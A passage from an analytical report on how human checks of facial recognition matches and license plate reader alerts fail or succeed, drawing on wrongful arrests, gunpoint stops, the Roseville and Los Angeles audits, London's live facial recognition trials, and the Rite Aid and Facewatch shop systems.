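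The Washington Post had counted eight wrongful arrests by January 2025, seven of which are on the ACLU's list. The eighth is the arrest of Jason Vernau, who spent three days in jail in Miami over a fraudulent $36,000 check. The software had identified him correctly, but the bank had sent police video of the wrong customer. Vernau was in the branch that day to cash a legitimate check for $1,500. An officer who compared his face with the video, however carefully, would have found a match. Either the time of the transaction or his bank records would have exposed the mistake.

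The Post also identified 75 police departments that used face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. The records from 17 of the 40 were not detailed enough to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the other 23 departments, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most of these cases, the officers also broke their own department's rules.

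Fifteen departments, nearly two-thirds of those with usable records, had arrested people after a face match without independent corroboration. Some of them may have corroborated most of their matches, so the figures don't show what share of arrests lacked corroboration, or how many of the people arrested were innocent. In Florence, Kentucky, police made arrests without independent corroboration in four cases. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still pending when the Post published. The local prosecutor said he trusted officers to use common sense in identifying suspects.

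The investigation is still strong evidence that officers often do not follow the lead-only rule. One officer wrote in a report that an uncorroborated result was a "100% match". The investigation found this problem in 15 of 23 departments, which suggests it is more common than the known wrongful arrests alone would show, since a few careless detectives could have made those.

### Skipped, contaminated or wrong

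The checks in these cases failed in three ways. Police skipped some checks. Others were contaminated, meaning that the match or an officer had already influenced the answer. In the rest, a person did the check as intended and got it wrong. Most of the four main cases involved more than one kind of failure.

| Case | Skipped | Contaminated | Done and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | His whereabouts | Lineup with a non-witness who knew of the match | The state examiner's choice |
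| Porcha Woodruff | A visit before the warrant | Lineup built on the search | None documented |
| Randal Reid | His whereabouts | Second warrant borrowed from the first | None documented |
| Angela Lipps | Her whereabouts, and which image West Fargo had searched | Detective's comparison after seeing the match | Possibly the same comparison |

The last two columns can be hard to separate. The Fargo detective may have accepted Lipps because of the match, or may simply have thought that the two women looked alike. People often mistake one face for another in experiments that involve no software. The two problems need different remedies. A reviewer who compares the faces before learning the software's answer can't be influenced by it, but may still choose a lookalike.

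In all four cases, police skipped corroboration that would have raised serious doubts and was usually not difficult to get. This supports holding operators responsible, since the detectives had far more opportunity than the vendor to find out where these people were. Police sometimes have a reason not to contact a suspect before an arrest, because a guilty person might flee or destroy evidence. But they can often check someone's job, home or vehicle without alerting them. In the investigation of the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol, often cited as a success for facial recognition, federal investigators also gathered phone locations and social media posts.

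The contaminated checks help explain why detectives skipped the better ones. After a lineup, Bussa had a face match and what looked like a witness, so he could reasonably claim to have investigated further. If he could not have counted the lineup, he would have had almost nothing to put in the warrant request. A rule that requires "further investigation" without defining it can therefore encourage police to do the easiest check, which often repeats the match.

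### The matches nobody counts

These cases can't show how often the human check works, because the matches that officers reject usually leave no public record. If reviewers let 14 false matches through, they might have caught another 14 (a catch rate of 50%) or another 1,386 (99%).

The total number of searches is also unknown. The Post reports that Clearview told potential investors that 3,100 US police departments used its tools. If each ran one search a week, they would run about 160,000 a year, and 14 wrongful arrests in six and a half years would be extremely few. But nobody knows how many wrongful arrests are missing from the ACLU's list. When the Post published, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure of the technology's use, so defendants may never learn that police used it to identify them. Kimberlee Williams's case took about five years to reach the list.

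The known cases are also a biased sample. Most of these people cleared their names by proving that they were somewhere else or looked different from the suspect. Someone who was home alone in the same city would have much more trouble doing so. Gatlin thinks he was with his family when the guard was attacked, but police arrested him eight months later and he had no way to prove it. The known cases may therefore make corroboration look easier and more reliable than it would be for the average false match.

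One rejected match did become public, because of what happened to Lipps. West Fargo's detectives had the same Clearview result and were investigating a similar fraud, but they decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone. Their decision is known only because they had also sent her name to Fargo.

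## License plate alerts and the errors an officer can catch

Detectives reviewing a face search have to decide whether two similar faces belong to one person. An officer who receives a license plate alert usually has an easier task, which is to check whether the plate on the car has the listed characters. But the alert can be wrong even when the plate matches exactly, because the hot list entry may be incomplete or out of date. Some alerts are based on a car's color and model, with no plate number to check.

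The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) collects such cases from press reports and court records. The institute represents residents who are suing San Jose and Norfolk over their plate readers. The article counts at least 27 cases since 2018 that involved fixed cameras, and the list below it has since grown to 37 entries. The machine made the mistake in about a third of the 27, and police entered wrong information or misinterpreted the data in the rest. Officers pointed guns at innocent people in nearly two-thirds of the cases, although such stops are more likely to reach the press.

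People caused most of the errors, which seems to favor the vendors, but the person who made the mistake was often not the operator. An officer may be checking a record that a clerk in another city typed weeks earlier.

### One wrong character

In April 2024, a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, misread a 7 on Brandon Upchurch's license plate as a 2 and alerted police officer Adrian Wilson. Police stopped Upchurch's red Dodge Ram and drew their guns. Upchurch at first refused to turn off the engine or get out, and repeatedly asked why they had pulled him over, according to Briefly's *A $7.5 billion cop-tech darling runs headfirst into human consequences*. Officers set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours. He was the truck's registered owner, and the plates were not stolen. After the arrest, Wilson told another officer that he thought the camera had "mis-hit."

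On February 11, 2026, police in Sherwood, Arkansas, ordered a couple out of their SUV at gunpoint after a Flock camera misread one digit on its plate. They handcuffed both parents while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the back. The officer had not noticed the difference between the two plates in time, according to the car news site Carscoops. Police realized their mistake several minutes later, and as they removed the handcuffs, one officer said of the cameras, "I'm not gonna say they're completely perfect."

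In both cases, the visual comparison in Flock's policy would probably have caught the error. An officer who compared the 7 on Upchurch's truck with the 2 in the alert would have had no reason to stop him. It is therefore fair to hold the operator responsible for errors like these. The Sherwood officer's remark also suggests that people may not check a system even when they know it is unreliable. Students in the flight experiments likewise followed wrong prompts from an aid they knew could make mistakes.

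Some misreads are harder to see. In June 2024, a camera in Morristown, Tennessee, misread the letter O as a zero, and police detained two grandparents at gunpoint while their three-year-old granddaughter watched from the car. People also confuse those two characters, so an officer could look carefully and still make the same mistake. Dirt on a plate led to a stop in Atherton, California, and a sheriff's office in South Carolina blamed another stop on a tinted plate cover. If the photograph is unclear, an officer who compares it with the transcription may only repeat the mistake. The officer has to read the plate on the car itself, or ask a dispatcher which vehicle the listed plate belongs to.

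### The misreads that Roseville caught

Police in Roseville, California, reviewed 1,427 Flock alerts from 2023 and 2024 about stolen cars and cars linked to felonies. The department reported that 1,011 of them (71%) were misreads and 416 were correct matches. None of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest.

The department requires several checks before a stop:

1. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the listed plate.
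2. The dispatcher asks the agency that made the entry whether it still wants the car.
3. If the plate appears to match, officers search the area where the camera saw the car.
4. An officer who finds the car reads the physical plate and repeats the number to the dispatcher.
5. Officers may stop the car only after the department confirms that there is still an active criminal violation connected with it.

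If Roseville's officers and dispatchers examined every alert, they caught all 1,011 misreads. In the face experiments, people who compared two faces rejected only about half to three-quarters of the software's errors. Roseville's result is unlikely to be luck. If the checks had let through 3 misreads in 1,000, the chance of no wrongful stops would have been only about 5%.

The true catch rate may be somewhat lower, because a misread also causes no stop if the officers are busy or the car has gone. The published totals don't separate those alerts from the ones somebody checked and dismissed, or show how many of the 416 correct matches were to stale entries. Even so, Roseville is the best evidence that human verification can work as a safeguard, at least for misreads. It probably helped that there were only about two alerts a day (1,427 in two years).

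The checks could not catch wanted cars that the cameras missed. In emails obtained by Business Insider, supervisors complained about missed cars and "blatant misreads," according to Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026). A Flock product manager wrote that he was "writing code as we speak" to improve the system. The cameras also kept producing the same false alert for one resident's car by confusing an 8 with a 9 on its plate. Officers learned to ignore the alert, which spares the driver a stop but could lead them to ignore a real one if someone steals the car.

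### What Flock says about accuracy

Flock did not dispute that Roseville had problems. A spokeswoman told Business Insider that the city had requested a "particularly unique deployment," with older hardware and cameras mounted higher and farther from traffic than the company usually recommends. Roseville said it set up the cameras to photograph only the backs of vehicles, to avoid recording faces and other identifying details. The police department also pointed out that the 71% applies only to automatic alerts, not to officers' manual searches, and said it was working with Flock to improve accuracy.

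Flock's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make the misreads the officers' fault. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* asks why Flock, which installs and maintains its own equipment, did not replace the older cameras.

Flock has at various times claimed accuracy between 93% and 99%, according to Jalopnik. Gadget Review's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap* reports a claim in the "high 90s," but adds that the company won't publish specific error rates because lighting and plate designs vary. The meaning of the 93% figure is also unclear. The Institute for Justice describes it as the share of passing plates that the cameras accurately capture, and calculates that it implies well over a billion wrong readings a month. That estimate assumes the cameras misread the other 7% of plates, but they may fail to photograph some of those plates at all,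 which wouldn't cause a false alert.

Jalopnik's headline gives the cameras' accuracy as 29%, but that figure is the share of alerts that were correct, not the share of plates read correctly. In the earlier example of a million reads, 200 of the cars were wanted, and software that read 99% of plates correctly was wrong in about half of its alerts. If only 82 cars were wanted, about 71% of the alerts would be false. So Roseville's figure doesn't disprove a claim of 99% accuracy, although the supervisors' complaints suggest that the cameras there performed worse than that.

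The 71% figure is more useful to the people who have to check alerts. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project at New York University called it "really beyond the pale" in Business Insider's *Flock misread license plates in 71% of the alerts it sent*. He argued that the technology is not safe to use without concrete rules on misreads. Roseville's experience partly supports him, because the department's own procedure kept about a thousand misreads from becoming stops.

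### An entry that fits the wrong car

In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, detained Joel Feder, an editor at the car website The Drive, and his wife in a store parking lot. Feder was test-driving a Range Rover. A California police department had listed a stolen vehicle's plate as "34 DTM," leaving out its small digits, and the Range Rover's plate had the same large characters. Kalmowitz (2026) reports in *A Flock Camera Error Ended With An Auto Journalist Detained By Police* that the officers told the couple that police in Minneapolis "definitely would've come at you with guns drawn."

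A camera can read every large character correctly and still produce this false alert, though news coverage tended to blame the camera. Hoggard (2026), in *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*, wrote that it had wrongly marked the car as stolen, and the Institute for Justice lists the case as a misread. An officer comparing the car with the entry would find that everything in the entry matched. The extra digits on the car might raise a doubt, but they wouldn't prove the alert wrong, because police sometimes list partial plates on purpose.

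Asking the California department for the full plate number would have settled whether the plate matched. Police had tracked Feder for days before they stopped him, so they had time to call. Their failure to do so is harder to excuse than a mistake in a sudden stop at night.

A motorist's recollection in Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) shows why partial plates are useful. About 30 years ago, the motorist saw a pickup weaving across a Utah highway and called 911 with its make and part of its plate number. Soon afterwards, the motorist passed the truck on the shoulder, where its driver was failing a sobriety test. The same account suggests that an alert for a partial Range Rover plate would probably have stayed in California in the 1990s because sending it farther took effort. A partial plate is a reasonable clue when police are looking for one truck on one road that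 morning. But an entry missing two digits can match as many as 100 plates, and a national camera network is much more likely to find the wrong one.

Police also create overly broad entries to make up for the cameras' mistakes. The Institute for Justice found cases in which officers entered several versions of one plate, partly in case the software confused similar characters. If a stolen car's plate contains an O, for example, an officer might also list the version with a zero. That helps police find the car if the camera misreads its plate, but the second version may belong to somebody else. If police stop that person, the stop looks like human error, although the officer added the second version partly because the software can confuse the two characters.

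Other entries are complete but wrong. Landes's *Database Error Leaves Colorado Driver Facing Repeated Police Stops* reports that police repeatedly stopped Kyle Dausman's truck because a clerk had mixed up similar plates. Officers who discovered the mistake could let him go, but they could not prevent further alerts because local police could not remove his plate from the state database.

### A car that is no longer wanted

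An audit by the Los Angeles Police Commission's inspector general shows that an alert can pass the visual comparison and still be wrong. The audit covered August and September 2025, when the department's cameras made 210.6 million plate reads. Data on how officers responded to alerts came only from the Axon cameras inside patrol cars, whose alerts involved 5,911 distinct plates. Police recovered 337 stolen cars after these alerts and made 74 arrests. In another 161 alerts, officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly, but investigation showed that the car was not stolen.

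The inspector general cites late hot list updates as an example of what goes wrong. According to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*, the police department also blamed the timing of updates, including delays by other agencies and by owners.

Comparing the 161 alerts with the 337 recoveries doesn't give a reliable error rate, because most alerts fall into neither group and the inspector general warns that the records are not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did. Officers recorded no action, or selected nothing, for 4,575 alerts, and selected an inaccurate outcome for another 1,182. Adding the 161 gives 5,918, more than the 5,911 plates even before counting any recovered cars, so the categories must overlap or contain errors.

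The inspector general does not say that all 161 alerts led to stops, although 404 Media reported that police had pulled over 161 innocent people. An officer could also have marked an alert "not stolen" after looking up the record, learning that the car was back with its owner and driving on. The 161 alerts may therefore include successful checks as well as wrongful stops, and no one can tell from the department's records how many there were of each.

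Oak Park, Illinois, published figures on stops that followed Flock alerts. In a typical reporting period, police released the driver because of data problems in a third or more of these stops, according to the Institute for Justice. This is roughly the share of accepted alerts that are false, the last quantity in the earlier formula. It suggests that officers can miss many errors before making a stop, though data from one suburb can't show how common this is elsewhere. The institute found no other place that regularly publishes such reports, and Oak Park ended its Flock contract in August 2025.

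A phone call can easily expose a stale entry, as a stop in Brookfield, Wisconsin, showed on August 6, 2026. Police pulled over Amber Newell with guns drawn after a Flock camera flagged her car in connection with a Milwaukee homicide. Brookfield officers then called the Milwaukee police, who said they no longer needed the car or the people in it (Quirk and Hanson, 2026, *Flock system mix-up, Brookfield traffic stop of wrong person*). The officers let her go. If they had called before the stop, they would have had no reason to make it.

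Newell said that Milwaukee police had also stopped her at gunpoint earlier that week and towed her car. If so, the department that made the entry left the alert active after it had already dealt with the car. In FOX6's *Flock system mix-up, Brookfield traffic stop of wrong person*, Newell said all she kept hearing was "it's their fault, it's not our fault." Milwaukee police attributed the mistake to their staff and stressed that Flock's camera was not at fault. Brookfield's police chief said his officers' actions were "consistent" with the information they had.

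Both departments were partly right. Milwaukee caused the false alert, and Brookfield could have discovered the error only by asking Milwaukee. A driver has even less chance of discovering such an error. In each of two older cases from the institute, in California and South Carolina, police recovered a stolen rental car but left it on a hot list, and officers later detained innocent people in it.

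### A match on color and model

In November 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo with tinted windows after an attempted carjacking at gunpoint. They did not have even a partial plate number, but Flock's software can also search for a vehicle by its appearance, and it found a red Alfa Romeo in which Hugo Parra was riding with friends. Police arrested everyone in the car. The man they were looking for had worn a gray hoodie and Parra's was white, according to Ars Technica's *Man jailed for a month despite Flock showing he was 5 miles from crime scene* (2026). A witness statement also helped connect Parra to the crime, and he spent nearly a month in jail.

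The photograph that led police to Parra was also evidence that they had the wrong car. A camera had recorded the friend's Alfa Romeo miles away, 23 seconds after police tried to stop the car they were looking for. A car would have needed to travel at more than 300 miles an hour to cover even two miles in that time. Flock's instruction to confirm the plate didn't help, because police had no plate number to compare. They needed to compare the time and place of the photograph with their own record of the chase.

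Searching for a car by appearance has the same weakness as searching for a face. The software looks for resemblance, and many cars unconnected to the crime resemble the one police want, sometimes in make, model and color. Police in Volusia County, Florida, searched for a black Dodge Durango after a fatal hit-and-run and arrested Lindsey Isaacs, who drove one. She spent 13 days in jail before her lawyer proved her innocence.

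Most of the misread cases ended within minutes or hours, because the plate or the registration showed that police had the wrong car. But Parra and Isaacs were in cars that fit the description, so reading their plates again could not clear them. Police also suspected them of serious crimes, which may have made officers less willing to release them. A second look at the photograph may therefore help least with the most damaging errors.

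An officer can misjudge what a driver did even when the camera identifies the right car. In September 2025, Sergeant Jamie Milliman of the Columbine Valley police in Colorado went to Chrisanna Elser's home in Denver and accused her of stealing a package in the town of Bow Mar. His evidence included Flock footage of her green Rivian driving through the town between 11:52 a.m. and 12:09 p.m. that day, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). The cameras had recorded her car correctly, but driving through the town was not evidence of theft. In Reidsville, North Carolina, police cited a Flock photograph when they accused a driver of reckless driving, but he could show that he had been somewhere else because he had a Wendy's receipt in the car.

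### Checking a plate before a high-risk stop

Checking a plate alert is simple at a desk, where the reviewer compares a few characters with a photograph and contacts the agency that listed the car. An officer on patrol may have to do this while driving, and in Los Angeles must also look up why the plate is listed. At 40 miles an hour, a patrol car travels nearly 300 feet while the officer looks at a screen for five seconds, and the other driver may turn off or change lanes in that time.

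Officers who respond to an alert from a fixed camera were usually not there when it photographed the car. They have to find the car in traffic and may mistake a similar one for it. Roseville requires a fresh reading of the physical plate to catch both this mistake and misreads.

The kind of stop also affects when officers discover a mistake. In an ordinary traffic stop, the officer walks up to the window, asks for the registration and can clear up a misread in a minute or two. In the high-risk stops that Los Angeles police describe, officers call for backup, draw their weapons and shelter behind their car while they order people out. Only afterwards do they examine the documents and the plate up close, so a check has to happen before a high-risk stop to protect anyone.

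Police have reasons for this caution. Los Angeles officers used high-risk tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests, and three of the people they arrested faced charges of possessing a firearm as a felon. But an innocent driver doesn't know why officers are pointing guns at the car, and may hesitate or argue, as Upchurch did. Officers who believe the car is stolen can easily mistake this for resistance.

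An officer can also make the right check in time and ignore the result. Shortly after midnight on September 27, 2026, Kimberly Yadon was driving her daughter and a friend, both 15, home from a bonfire in Gunnison, Colorado. Officer Chester Morris had received a Flock alert for a stolen vehicle whose plate differed from hers by one character. The image was blurry, and Morris thought it matched her car. He asked a dispatcher to run the plate, then to try again with the letter O instead of a zero. Neither search found a record of a stolen car, according to Focal News' *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026), which cites his incident report and body camera video.

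Morris kept following the car, with two sheriff's deputies behind him, then stopped it and drew his handgun. He lowered the weapon when he recognized Yadon's daughter from his work at her school. "This will probably be the wrong vehicle," he told the deputies. One of them replied that he had run the same check and also found no record.

Morris acted against evidence he already had, whereas people who followed wrong prompts in the flight experiments had mostly failed to look at the other evidence. One possible reason is that "no record" doesn't explain why the alert went off, so an officer who trusts the alert may suspect that he gave the dispatcher the wrong characters. Morris seems to have asked about the plate he saw on the car. After Yadon drove away, the dispatcher told Morris that the stolen plate belonged to a trailer. Asking about the plate on the hot list before the stop would have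 given him a much better reason to doubt the alert.

The Gunnison police apologized to the family and later stopped responding to Flock alerts. Yadon and her daughter question whether race played a part, because Morris searched only the friend, a Black boy. The family consulted lawyers but decided not to sue, according to Focal News' *Gunnison family demands accountability after Flock camera error* (2026).

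Checking the vehicle type could also have helped in Aurora, Colorado, in August 2020. Police there ordered four children, aged 6 to 17, to lie face down in a parking lot at gunpoint, and handcuffed two of them. The family was in an SUV, but police said its plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020). Such a mismatch is a strong warning, but it doesn't prove that the alert is false, because thieves sometimes move plates between vehicles. In the two months of the Los Angeles review, police recovered 24 stolen plates from vehicles that nobody had reported stolen.

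Two states can issue the same plate number, so an officer who confirms only the letters and digits could miss an error in the state. Gadget Review cites a 2021 test by IPVM, a publication that covers the surveillance industry, in which about 10% of readings had the wrong state.

Roseville avoids some of these problems by giving the first checks to a dispatcher, who can look at the photograph on a screen without having to drive. That is practical with two alerts a day. Oakland's Flock cameras produced more than 1.09 million hot list alerts in 2025, or nearly 3,000 a day, according to Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*. Spending one minute on each would take about 50 staff hours a day. Oakland's officers left some of the stolen-vehicle alerts switched off. A department that receives so many alerts can't make every one safe just by telling officers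 to check it.

### Which check catches which error

Comparing the characters is the only check in Flock's instruction, and it reliably addresses only one of the four errors.

| Error | Example | What comparing the plate shows | Check that could prevent the stop | Who can remove the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread | Brandon Upchurch in Toledo, and the couple in Sherwood | Usually reveals the error, unless the characters look alike or the image is poor | Read the physical plate and look up the listed vehicle | The vendor, through better software and cameras, and the department, through better camera placement |
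| Incomplete entry | The Range Rover in Plymouth | The plate agrees with the part that police listed | Get the full plate number from the agency that made the entry | The agency that made the entry |
| Stale entry | Amber Newell in Brookfield, and probably many of the 161 Los Angeles alerts | The plate agrees | Ask the agency that made the entry whether it still wants the car | The agency that made the entry |
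| Match on description alone | Hugo Parra in San Diego | There is no listed plate to compare | Compare the time and place of the photograph with those of the crime, and look for other evidence | The investigators who run the search and decide what counts as a match |

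## Live face alerts in streets, shops and casinos

A live facial recognition system works much like a plate reader, but it compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police or a business wants to find. When a score exceeds the threshold, the operator receives an alert with the camera image and the watchlist picture.

The operator of a live system sees one proposed match and has seconds to judge it before the person walks away, whereas a detective who searches a database after a crime may get dozens of candidates and have weeks to investigate them. But the person flagged by a live system is still nearby, so an officer can go up to them and ask who they are. The officer can then corroborate the match by checking an identity document or scanning a fingerprint, which can take only minutes.

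Watchlists are also much smaller than the databases that detectives search. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on live facial recognition in London, cites 130 police deployments with an average watchlist of 15,537 people. It also reports a National Physical Laboratory test of the London system. At a threshold of 0.6, the software wrongly flagged about 1 in 60,000 passers-by when the list held 1,000 people, and 1 in 6,000 when it held 10,000. A list ten times longer produced about ten times as many false alerts, as the earlier formula predicts.

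### The London trials of 2018 and 2019

London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. University of Essex researchers watched the last six tests, in the control room and on the street. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) analyzes 42 of the alerts from those six tests.

- Officers rejected 16 alerts and judged 26 credible.
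- They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22.
- Identity checks showed that 8 of the 22 were the right person and 14 were not.

If all 16 rejected alerts were false, there were 30 false alerts and the officers rejected 53% of them. If the alerts for the four people lost in the crowd were also false, the officers rejected 47%. Both figures are close to the bottom of the range for people comparing two faces in the laboratory.

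These are estimates, because nobody checked the identities of the people whose alerts officers rejected, and some of them may have been wanted. In one test, an officer ran out of the police van to stop someone while colleagues were deciding that the two pictures probably showed people of different ages. The person was on the watchlist. In another test, officers on the street stopped a wanted person whose match the control room had rejected.

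The officers became more skeptical with practice. In the first two tests the researchers watched, in Stratford, officers accepted all five alerts they could act on, all of which were false. In the next four tests, they rejected 16 of 25 apparent false alerts (64%). Some of these were easy to spot, including two in which the software matched people of different sexes.

Working conditions made it difficult to compare faces carefully. In Stratford, officers stood so close to the cameras that a flagged person passed them within seconds. Standing farther away would have given the control room more time, but officers would have lost more people in the crowd. In Soho, the radio and tablets failed, so an officer decided quickly and went after someone on foot. Police later reviewed the two pictures and saw important differences. At another test, the system produced one alert in ten hours. Officers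 who had been bored all day suddenly had to act, and they stopped the wrong person.

Fussey and Murray also describe a "presumption to intervene." At one test, the officers' approach was to stop the person whenever the control room was divided. At the last test, street officers received alerts on handheld devices at the same time as the control room, and often acted before it had decided. Five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists to a side street. The control room then rejected the match. According to Fussey and Murray, street officers stopped three people that day on false matches that the control room had rejected. Counting those three, the control room rejected 19 of the 30 apparent false alerts (63%). If its decisions had been final, police would have stopped the wrong person 11 times instead of 14, but would also have missed at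 least one wanted person.

The watchlist also had outdated entries. One of the eight people the software identified correctly was no longer wanted, because the courts had already dealt with the case. Comparing the pictures could not reveal that, just as comparing license plates cannot reveal that a stolen car has been recovered.

### Today's figures

The Metropolitan Police now report far fewer mistakes. Live facial recognition led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Over about the same period, the cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced 10 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Officers did not stop four of the 10 people and spoke briefly to the other six, the Thames Gazette's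 *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports. In the trials, 14 of 22 stops were of the wrong person. The recent figures imply a share below 1%, based on six mistaken stops and at least 962 correct ones.

Holgate and Farbey report 12 false alerts between January 1 and October 10, 2025, four of which led to no contact with the person. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives the same total for the whole of 2025, from more than three million faces scanned.

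Eight of the 10 false alerts in the annual report involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The police said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends partly on who walked past the cameras. If half of those people were Black and the software had the same false alert rate for every ethnic group, eight or more of the 10 false alerts would involve Black people about 5% of the time by chance. If a quarter were Black, this would happen less than once in 2,000 times. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because false matches occur when passers-by resemble someone on it.

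A low number of false alerts also doesn't show that a system finds the people police want. London's rail police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). In Croydon, where the Metropolitan Police mounted cameras on street fixtures and monitored them remotely, about 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests (SC Media, 2026, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*). The two trials scanned similar numbers of people, so location and the choice of watchlist probably strongly affect the results.

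### Algorithm, threshold or operator

The fall in mistaken stops could have come from better software, a higher threshold or more careful officers. The trials used a threshold of 0.55. According to Holgate and Farbey, the police used 0.6 from January 2020, raised it to 0.62 in July 2024 and settled on 0.64 later that month.

Fussey and Murray list the score of each alert in the last four trials, so readers can work out which alerts the system would still have raised at a higher threshold. The table leaves out the four people officers lost in the crowd.

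| Threshold | Correct alerts remaining | Apparent false alerts remaining |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.55 (used in the trials) | 8 | 25 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.64 | 3 | 0 |

Raising the threshold to 0.60 would have removed 22 of the 25 false alerts, while the officers rejected only 16 of them. But it would also have removed two of the eight correct matches, and a threshold of 0.64 would have removed five. Newer software may score the same faces differently, so the table can't show how many wanted people the London cameras miss today.

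The threshold does not explain all of the improvement. At 0.60, a third of the alerts left in the table would still have been false, but only 2.1% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were false between January and early September 2024, when the threshold was mostly 0.60. A better algorithm is a likely reason, although clearer watchlist photographs, better camera positions or more wanted people in the crowd could also have helped.

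The false alert rate then fell further, from one in 33,435 faces in that period of 2024 to no more than one in 250,000 in 2025. Holgate and Farbey describe a change of threshold between the two periods but no change of algorithm, so the new threshold is the most likely cause.

There is little sign that officers have become better at comparing faces. In 2025, they made no contact with the person after four of the 12 false alerts (33%), compared with 53% in the trials. Twelve alerts are too few to show a decline, and officers may have lost some of the four people rather than rejected the match. A lower share could also result from a high threshold, which removes obvious mistakes, such as a match between a man and a woman, and leaves the operator with the closest lookalikes.

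London now avoids false arrests mostly because there are few false alerts, and secondarily because officers talk to the people they stop. This is good evidence for human verification that includes corroboration, but much weaker evidence for the visual comparison that comes first.

### Shaun Thompson and his brother

On February 23, 2024, police stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence, after the cameras near London Bridge flagged him. The software had matched him with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly seriously injuring Thompson. A higher threshold may not prevent such a match, because brothers can look very alike.

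The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but they still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after he showed them a picture of his passport on his phone and they looked up his brother's police record.

The human check worked in one sense, since the officers suspected a mistake and further evidence confirmed it. But Thompson had to provide that evidence under threat of arrest, even though the officers' doubts had already given them a reason to let him go. The police count of false arrests doesn't include this kind of harm.

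Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, took the police to court. The police revised their policy in September 2024 and later agreed to pay Thompson a settlement over the original claim. He and Carlo then challenged the new policy, arguing that it left officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras. The court dismissed that claim on April 21, 2026. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges found the policy's rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. They did not rule on whether facial recognition is a good policing tool, and Thompson and Carlo had not asked them to decide whether its use was proportionate. The judgment therefore doesn't establish that the human check is adequate.

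The new policy covers that check in more detail than Flock's instruction or a rule that a match is only a lead. Specially trained officers must consider what might have caused a false alert. An alert must not automatically lead to a stop, and officers should make further enquiries before an arrest, search or detention because an alert alone is not enough to justify one. But the policy also sets a "general expectation" that officers will approach the person, subject to their review of the match and any risk. An officer who is unsure may therefore still find it easier to stop someone than to explain why they didn't.

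### Rite Aid's shop alerts

Shop employees usually have fewer ways to check a match than London's officers. They can't consult a police database and generally can't require a customer to show identification. They can watch the customer, ask them to leave or call the police, but none of these actions tests whether the match is right.

Rite Aid, an American drugstore chain, used live facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, filed a complaint against the company in December 2023. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled without a trial, so no court has ruled on them.

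According to the complaint, the watchlist held tens of thousands of people whom Rite Aid suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. Many of the pictures were of poor quality, and some came from employees' phones or news reports. The system sent alerts to employees, who followed customers around the store, searched them, ordered them out or called the police. In one case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

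The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid never asked its two vendors whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy. In its contract with Rite Aid, one vendor disclaimed any warranty that the facial recognition would be accurate or reliable. That gives a customer a strong reason to run its own tests, but the FTC said that Rite Aid did not test the system before using it or track how often its alerts were false.

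According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not adequately train employees or warn them that the system could produce false matches. The company later required employees to report false matches but did not make sure they did. Without those reports, it could not learn which pictures were causing them.

A check by the employee in the store is not enough, as one example shows. A single watchlist entry produced more than 900 alerts in five days at over 130 stores across the United States, more than any shoplifter could have visited in that time. An employee who received one of these alerts saw only a customer who seemed to resemble a picture, but anyone looking at the alerts from all the stores would have seen at once that most were false. Even careful employees could not have stopped the alerts, whereas head office or the vendor could have done so by removing the entry.

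The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC held the company responsible for the pictures, the lack of testing and the training, and did not blame individual employees for the false accusations. It did not bring charges against the vendors.

### Facewatch and its reviewers

Facewatch, a British company, supplies live facial recognition to shops and manages a watchlist of people shops have reported for theft or abuse. It says trained people review matches before shops receive an alert, which should give employees more protection than Rite Aid's employees had. It has also claimed 99.98% accuracy.

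The 99.98% figure could mean that 0.02% of alerts are false, in which case an employee who receives five alerts a day would see a false one about every 1,000 days. It could also mean that the software wrongly flags 0.02% of all customers. A shop with 1,000 visitors a day would then have a false match about every five days, before any human review. An employee who hears only "99.98%" can't tell which is right, and may see little reason to question an alert in either case.

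Three complaints from customers of British shops show different ways in which a review can fail:

- In 2024, a woman whom BBC News called Sara described how an employee at a Home Bargains store had called her a thief, searched her bag and told her to leave. Facewatch later acknowledged an error. If its reviewers had looked at the match, they had accepted a lookalike.
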